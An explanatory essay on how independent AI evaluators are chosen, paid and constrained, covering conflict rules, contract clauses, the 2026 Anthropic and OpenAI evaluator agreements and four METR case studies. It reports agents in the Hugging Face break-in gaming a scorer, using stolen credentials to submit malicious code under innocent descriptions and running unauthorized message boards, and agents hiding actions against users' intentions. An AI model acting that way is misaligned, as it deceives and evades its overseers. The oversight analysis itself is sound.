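AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer. Brundage and colleagues also want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A useful disclosure would include amounts. For example, a reader of an Accenture report on Claude should know how much Accenture earns from Claude-related work, because "we have a partnership" could mean $1 million or $1 billion.

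Disclosing a financial interest lets readers discount an auditor's report, but it doesn't make the auditor more honest. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that lead auditors own no direct shares in the company they audit. Other team members could own some if they disclosed them, because a complete ban might exclude too many experts, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

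A cooling-off period is a minimum wait before someone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. It reduces the temptation to please a future employer and keeps people from judging work they recently did. Brundage and colleagues accept that long waits may be impractical while there are so few experts, as long as auditors justify and prominently disclose any exception. The wait before an auditor joins a developer may be easier to enforce, since it keeps nobody out of auditing.

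OpenAI's rules for its four assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. But OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will work there, and may screen them for conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI so much control. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, a conflict the magazine disclosed.) Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out its sharpest critics. It would be better if OpenAI checked only for security risks and someone else judged the conflicts.

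### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program in which individuals would first qualify in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and could then add specialties such as biosecurity. Organizations could qualify through their certified staff and quality controls, and governments could require accreditation of anyone who audits the AI they buy. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit, so that newcomers can learn.

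Accreditation establishes that an auditor is competent, which isn't the same as being independent. Accenture could probably qualify easily.

Brundage and colleagues look to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a model for keeping AI auditors independent. The United States created it after Enron and other accounting scandals to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards, inspects audits, and can fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than a government agency and move faster.

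Such a body could itself become dependent on the industry. Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single country controls it. These rules would make the body more trustworthy but slower to set up, and it would need new laws before it could punish anyone. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public reports on audit quality, published at least every three months.

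The body would probably do the most good by repeating audits. A second auditor would get the same access as the first, and the body would compare their conclusions. If auditors hired by companies regularly reached milder conclusions than auditors the body had picked, the body would have direct evidence that the way companies choose and pay auditors affects the results. Each repeat would require a second fee and more staff time, and the developer would have to open its systems twice.

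## Agreeing on scope, publication and redaction

An evaluator that funds its own work still has to sign a contract before a developer shows it anything confidential. The contract specifies which questions the evaluator may investigate, which models and people it may examine, and how much it may publish. Outsiders seldom see these contracts, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes parts of some.

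One clause in OpenAI's contract lets a tester use its results for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI defines confidential information broadly, to include the tester's own work, the terms of the contract, and the output of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the date the tester wants to publish. If a tester found that a helpful-only version gives working instructions for a chemical weapon, and OpenAI never released that version, the tester would seem to need permission to report the finding even after the ordinary version went on sale.

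OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published after such a review. But the quoted clause doesn't limit the review to those two purposes, so it gives OpenAI editorial control, meaning a developer's power to approve or change what an evaluator publishes, beyond removing confidential facts. Reuters points out that technology companies usually bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information without consent, but most of those firms aren't responsible for telling the public whether the company's product is dangerous.

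### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman also pledged, on September 12 according to thezvi, that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access".

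Evaluators answered with their open letter of September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve evaluation organizations. Reuters counted more than 200 signatories by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't pay them according to their findings.
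2. Each company takes in several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence, access and terms. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators can also go straight to the company's board.
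4. The company can't retaliate for an unflattering conclusion, for instance with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees. Customers' data is an exception.

The signatories offer AEF-1 as an example of terms that put such conditions into practice. Its main advantage, besides the rules on time, fees and conflicts of interest described earlier, is that a contract can simply refer to it. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have already used it. The signatories say far more work is needed.

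In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to the letter's test of independence, arguing that the Forum's members share staff and donors with each other and with the industry. For example, Page Hedley, who signed the letter as head of Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The letter's conditions on ownership, business and pay would not catch such a tie, which is a real gap. The members also stand to gain work if every company has to take in evaluators. But neither point is a reason to give developers more control over what evaluators publish.

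### The October talks

The one-page White House accord doesn't specify how independent reviews should work, so the companies and the evaluators had to settle that themselves. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control.

The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That rule would prevent some leaks but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

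By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic had become more flexible. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

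OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its 2025 statement that it reviews and approves publications, or with its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions on their own. The reply may describe what OpenAI wanted from then on, but it didn't accurately describe the company's past practice.

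### Clause by clause

The table gives a weak and a strong version of each clause, as judged by someone who wants to rely on the report.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | Developer's fear | Evaluator's fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Claims the company picked | Agreed claims, plus time to follow other leads | An endless search for faults | Only safe questions |
| Models and records | Named models, and records the company thinks relevant | Every version in use, and a list of anything withheld | Leaked training methods | The problem is in a model that isn't on the list |
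| Staff | The company chooses, and may sit in | The evaluator chooses, and talks to people alone | Offhand remarks reported as fact | Critics kept out of reach |
| Duration | A fixed end date | At least 20 business days, extended if records arrive late | A delayed release | Running out of time |
| Methods | The company approves each test | The evaluator decides, within safety rules set beforehand | Dangerous or wasteful tests | Tests that flatter the model |
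| Factual correction | The company approves the draft | The company comments by a deadline, and the evaluator decides | Errors in a report that people trust | Arguments about tone |
| Redaction | Anything "confidential" | A short list of categories | Lost secrets, or help for attackers | A conclusion without its evidence |
| Statements about redactions | Only the company may mention them | The evaluator says whether they matter | Readers assume the worst | Readers don't know that anything is missing |
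| Disagreement | The company has the last word | An agreed outsider decides, and the evaluator may announce that it has quit | An outsider who misjudges what is secret | A quiet end to the contract |

The wording of the questions in a contract can determine the result before testing starts. If an evaluator is hired to check whether a model refuses 99% of the company's own weapons requests, they may confirm the figure and never learn that some customers get the model without its filters. Asking whether any customer can get usable weapons instructions from any version would cover that case.

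Apollo's agreement with OpenAI names four claims, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means that a model covertly works against its developer. A precise claim is easier to judge, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about keeping control of AI are mostly too vague to verify and leave out important questions. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. A contract can allow for both named claims and open-ended investigation, for example by reserving a fifth of the evaluator's time for whatever it thinks is important.

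OpenAI may withhold records from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold them merely because they are unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can hardly check the reason for withholding a file it doesn't know exists, so OpenAI should have to list what it withheld and why.

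Evaluators can address developers' fear of leaks. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by code names. These measures limit evaluators' independence less than a ban on working with two companies would. However, outsiders have to trust that METR follows its own policy.

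A fixed end date lets a developer reduce scrutiny by handing over records late. The METR and Redwood investigators of the Hugging Face break-in planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, partly because they noticed gaps in the data. A contract could extend the deadline by however long the evaluator spends waiting for something it has requested.

Letting the company read a draft is useful because outsiders make mistakes. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it made minor edits after the participating companies commented. The danger is that companies may use a review for accuracy to seek changes in emphasis. Evaluators could ask for corrections in writing, with evidence, and publish a list of the changes they made.

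Redaction is the hardest clause to draft because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, competitors would like to know how a company rewards its model during training, and the same details might explain why the model cheats. If the company removes them, readers see the conclusion but can't judge it. Cotra gives three reasons to publish as much evidence as possible. Rival companies can copy each other's safety methods, which they find difficult to share privately. Scientists outside the companies can help set standards. And everyone can see whether the evaluator did a good job, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

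Anthropic agreed to a fairly strong clause in a less sensitive setting, when three research groups studied how people use Claude. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The agreements explicitly let the groups publish findings inconvenient for the company. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. The term "confidential information" is still a weak point because it could cover almost anything unless the contract defines it.

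A redaction statement is a published note saying whether removed material mattered to the evaluator's conclusions. In the weapons case it might read, "The company removed the requests that got through. We have seen them, and they support our figure of 94%," or, "The company removed the failure rate for business customers, so readers can't tell whether those customers are at risk." Neither note reveals a secret, but the first should give readers much more confidence in the report than the second.

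Evaluators don't always use the rights they have. The open letter lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as an early use of AEF-1. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that its need for good relations with companies affected the work. METR contested few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

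METR also offered the companies a "silent exit", which let them drop out unnoticed. This probably persuades more companies to join, but if those with the most to hide leave, the public sees only the better results. Unpublished scores caused the same problem at Chatbot Arena.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have named an outsider to settle disputes. A retired judge or a security-cleared lawyer could decide within a week whether a disputed passage falls into one of the agreed categories. If a developer won't accept this, the evaluator should at least be able to take the dispute to the company's board and announce publicly that it has stopped work.

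### What the two companies agreed to

By October 15, a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. A month later, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

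| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication and other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | What the narrow task needs | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | Not tied to a named evaluator | More information than tier 1 | No approval needed; the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
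| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR, six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Company computers, office space, and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | As in tier 2; customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits |
| OpenAI and Apollo (six people, four months) | Four claims about subversion | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
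| OpenAI and METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| OpenAI and Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety documents, approved researchers | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
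| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.)

Anthropic's third tier comes closest to the letter's conditions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and may demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for off-limits material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

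Evaluators in the lower tiers have a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio may hope for a higher tier from the company whose report it is judging. Anthropic hasn't said that moving up depends on the findings, and a trial period is reasonable for people who will handle dangerous information. But the letter rules out any reward that depends on findings, and better access is valuable to an evaluator. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria for moving up, such as a clean security record and a set number of completed reviews.

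OpenAI's four agreements vary more. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. Apollo can look at training, testing and internal use, but only for evidence about its four claims. Apollo's redaction terms are good. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how the missing evidence affects its conclusions and their ability to check them. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

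### What employees tell Apollo

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week during training. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, report the gap based on those records. If the records are unclear, Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation, an official statement that the system was switched off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it apparently can't publish what the engineer said.

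The rule is sensible because an employee may be wrong or repeating a rumor, and a report that people trust shouldn't present hearsay as fact. Accountants also look for documents to support what a client's staff tell them.

However, some important facts leave no record, such as a manager's stated reason for canceling a test. Asking for an attestation could also expose the person who talked, especially when only a few people could have known. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious worry will probably stay silent under that rule, particularly since OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers over information they had shared in an outside collaboration.

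A better rule would let Apollo publish a statement labeled as unconfirmed, without naming the speaker, and print OpenAI's response beside it. Apollo could also let any employee first contact it privately, and involve OpenAI only when it wants to see documents.

### Employee-level access and the case for pilots

The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can do both without asking. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access.

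A more important criticism, from Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could assess all four of Apollo's claims very well without learning whether managers had ignored a rule about when to stop a release. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said he had watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

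OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The claim about standards is only partly true, because AEF-1 already existed and METR and Transluce had both used it, though it doesn't settle every question that arises when outsiders work inside a company.

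There are still good reasons to start small. Six people can't examine all of OpenAI in four months. The Hugging Face investigators had so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. A narrow question is more likely to produce an answer that others can check. A short project also lets both sides test the security rules before the evaluator sees anything more sensitive. And since no law forced OpenAI to let anyone in, it might have refused all access if asked for everything at once.

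This argument applies better to some of the four than to others. Transluce and Apollo are testing a new way of working with OpenAI, and Apollo calls its project a first step toward broader access. METR had already worked inside OpenAI twice that summer, and Anthropic had given METR employee-like access a month before OpenAI announced its narrower terms. OpenAI may have had other reasons to be more cautious, but it already had experience working with METR.

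A company can also keep calling a limited arrangement a pilot for years. To prevent this, the contract can set a date for reviewing the terms, state what wider access would include, and let the evaluator disclose publicly if the company refuses to grant it. Transluce has the clearest next step of the four. It and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and examine how test results affect release decisions.

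## Judging a finished examination: four cases from 2026

A contract settles what evaluators may examine and publish, but most people see only the report that comes out at the end, and have to work out the terms behind it. METR took part in four examinations in 2026 on very different terms:

- In February and March, it assessed the AI agents that four developers were using internally.
- It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.
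- From July 21 to August 11, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.
- Between July 29 and August 16, the two organizations investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Because METR worked on all four cases, the differences between them probably come more from the terms and the subject than from who did the work.

### What a report should disclose

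Accurate test results can still mislead if nobody explains how they came about. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that auditors fill in a short standard form, or put the same facts in their report. The form has six parts:

- Who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record.
- What they evaluated and why, whether they will repeat the work, and what would make the result obsolete.
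- How they did it, and how to interpret the scores.
- What access, time, computing power and money they had.
- Who selected them and who paid them, under the heading "integrity".
- Whether anyone independent reviewed the methods, and how readers can get errors corrected.

In every part, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of the work.

Staufer and colleagues then graded 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025. Each part got 0 if the report left it out, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. Only three of the 20 disclosed anything about integrity, and all three were developers' own papers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero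 on integrity, although who chose and paid the evaluator matters most when the evaluator is an outsider.

The grades measure disclosure, not quality. A report that admitted nobody had reviewed it and explained why would get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues also found that most of the 21 regulations, company policies and other frameworks they examined give little guidance on reporting, so evaluators have mostly had to decide for themselves what to disclose.

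Canada's AI safety institute gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED. Evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the report should add that the true figure for similar questions is probably between 74% and 89%. Readers can then see that another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

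The Canadian guidance also says evaluators shouldn't publish questions about building weapons, methods that get past safeguards, or test questions that could end up in a model's training data. They can instead describe how they wrote and checked the questions. ISED suggests different amounts of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs to know exactly what to fix. A good audit can therefore have a short public version. That version becomes a problem when it leaves out something that would change a reader's mind and the evaluator isn't free to mention the gap.

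Neither list has a separate item for the developer's power over the text, which varied widely in METR's work. With that added, a reader can put six questions to any published audit:

1. Who chose the questions, and which ones did the parties rule out?
2. What did the evaluators see, and who picked it?
3. What did the company remove, and could the evaluators mention the removals?
4. Who paid, whether in money, computing power or access?
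5. Who could change the wording or stop publication?
6. Which model, system and dates does the conclusion cover, and what would make it out of date?

If a report leaves one of these questions unanswered, the simplest step is to ask the evaluator, and even "We aren't allowed to say" is a useful answer.

### Four developers and a silent exit

METR's Frontier Risk Report is about "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run autonomously inside a company without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against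 security measures.

The companies had less control over the text than in METR's earlier work, when some agreements required METR to submit reports for approval. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but didn't ask for their approval.

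The main weakness is that a company could drop out unnoticed until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR had prepared the private reports by then, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. The report is therefore much better evidence about the four companies that stayed than about the industry as a whole.

The redaction statement is also weaker than it seems. METR states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR itself judged what was important, and it noted a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to the risk. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. The companies could also anonymize facts about themselves, so a business choosing among the four would learn little about which one had which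 problem.

METR admitted that its need for good relations affected the work. One reader of its newsletter replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

But the admission makes METR's most worrying findings more believable. Every concession METR describes favored the companies, so if the report is wrong about them, it probably makes them look better than they were. It still contains many findings that the companies can't have welcomed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents hid what they had done.

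### A correct conclusion with weak evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR checked that argument using the relevant section of the report, additional non-public material from Anthropic and some information from an earlier review. This examination comes closest of the four to an audit because METR judged a specific claim against the evidence for it.

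METR found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer would be 5% of the result.

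METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic's argument was about full automation, but AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of the work, and that might be dangerous too.

With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The absence of reports is probably weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it.

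"METR agrees that the risk is very low" and "METR finds Anthropic's case inadequate" would therefore both have been accurate headlines. Readers need the first to decide whether to worry about Opus 4.6, and the second to decide how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report. The second matters because a flawed survey could produce the same reassuring answer about a dangerous model.

METR also handled corrections well. It expected Anthropic to revise the section, so it published its original review, an updated review covering the expected changes, and an appendix explaining the differences. If it had published only the update, readers would have seen an improved section and a milder review without knowing how weak the first version was. METR promised another update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

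### A long report for OpenAI and a short one for the public

Embedded testers can learn a great deal that readers of their reports never find out. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week trial in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their main tasks were to estimate how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. Staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the system.

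The only public version of the two evaluators' 61-page report is a broad summary released on October 22. The evaluators couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own, so readers can't tell whether the summary is complete or heavily cut.

Keeping the full report private is reasonable because it describes weaknesses that people or models could exploit. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, also reports that the evaluators never intended the pilot to give the public full transparency. But neither reason justifies hiding whether OpenAI removed anything from the summary.

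According to CNA, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. So in October the public learned that a system had been weak in July, and had only the company's word that it had improved. The contract could have reserved a few days for the same two people to test the system again.

The terms behind a report can vary even when the evaluator and the company are the same, so readers can't infer them from the names on it. METR (2026) began its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. The monitoring pilot followed a month later with undisclosed redactions, while the Hugging Face report in August describes its redactions at length. Apollo Research has since obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions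 and limits of its work at OpenAI, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the arrangement.

### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working for METR as a contractor. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain their terms unusually fully. On July 29, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

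1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, contribute to their behavior?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym, and the others closely resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. But three more questions from METR's proposal were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were also out of scope. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later.

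**The choice of questions affected which causes the report could identify.** Wijk and colleagues found that ExploitGym contributed to the problem. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. That seems right but is only part of the explanation. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, weeks before the ExploitGym runs in question. Finding out why was outside the scope of the investigation, so a reader could easily conclude that a better test would have solved the problem.

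METR's own standard for a full investigation is much higher. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior, search the training data for similar incidents and interview staff. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, and METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

The Hugging Face team interviewed nine researchers in some depth and got the agents' transcripts. It couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The team could therefore read the agents' reasoning but couldn't test whether their behavior changed under different conditions.

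**More time made the report much better.** For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

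The investigators then checked for gaps themselves. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check is imperfect because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, but it is better than taking the company's word that nothing was missing.

If the investigators had stopped after the two planned days, they would have misunderstood "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages. They first thought it referred to a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually that of an agent coordinating much of the others' work.

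**OpenAI gave METR free computing but limited how fast the investigators could work.** METR took no fee, but accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in six days. That would pay for an entire audit at the lowest assurance level, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. OpenAI raised the limit on the investigators' speed tenfold between the first visit and the last.

The credits paid for OpenAI's own models, so the AI agents that did much of the analysis ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The investigators noticed no lies, but can't rule them out.

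A rival's model might have been a more neutral reader, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers would have avoided that, though such a model might have made more mistakes.

**Readers can see most of the gaps.** OpenAI could redact anything non-public. Wijk and colleagues state on the cover that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, and notes in the text mark particular removals. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Training was already outside the agreed questions, so readers learn little about it.

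### Whether the Hugging Face investigation was independent

Wijk and colleagues call their investigation independent and think it "sets an excellent precedent" for similar outside investigations. Critics reply that OpenAI chose the dates, could veto questions, could remove any non-public fact, supplied the computing power and will decide whether to invite METR next time. Some want an investigator with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's consent.

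The investigators concede part of this. They revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected how they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their answers to the seven questions.

The best evidence in the outside investigators' favor is the content of their report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared it with the one OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI's 37-page report includes none of the agents' actual messages and omits the prompt its researchers gave them. The outside report runs to 91 pages, quotes the agents at length and at least summarizes their instructions. It also found that the agents broke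 into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and not, as the usual account has it, to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers.

But the outside report doesn't verify OpenAI's. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was out of scope. A reader who sees the two side by side might assume METR had confirmed what OpenAI wrote.

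METR's findings are probably correct, but the critics are right that the report's scope was limited. It is a trustworthy account of what about 1,200 agents did on a message board in one week of July. It is not an independent account of the whole incident, because OpenAI kept control of the subjects that matter most for whether it could happen again, especially training and safeguards.

The next investigators may find it harder to get help from staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the three safety researchers OpenAI has since dismissed were closely involved with this report.

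### The four cases side by side

| | Frontier Risk Report | Review of Anthropic's section | OpenAI monitoring pilot | Hugging Face investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | One type of risk, assessed at all four companies | Whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion | How well one monitoring system worked | Seven agreed questions, one of them from OpenAI |
| What the evaluators saw | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | The section and additional non-public material | Code, monitor settings, documents and about a dozen staff | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model |
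| Removals | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant | Readers can compare the original and updated reviews | The evaluators couldn't disclose them | A statement on the cover and notes in the text |
| Payment | No fee, under METR's usual policy | No fee, under METR's usual policy | No fee to METR, under its usual policy | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits |
| Power over the text | Companies could comment, redact their own facts or leave silently | METR revised its review to match expected changes in the section | OpenAI could redact the summary | OpenAI could redact, and its comments led to changes in emphasis and tone |
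| What the conclusion covers | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models | The system as it was on July 21 or earlier | June 26 to July 13, mostly from July 7 |
| Most useful for learning | How risky internal agents were at four companies | Whether the company had made its case | That the system had weaknesses | What the agents did and why they said they did it |

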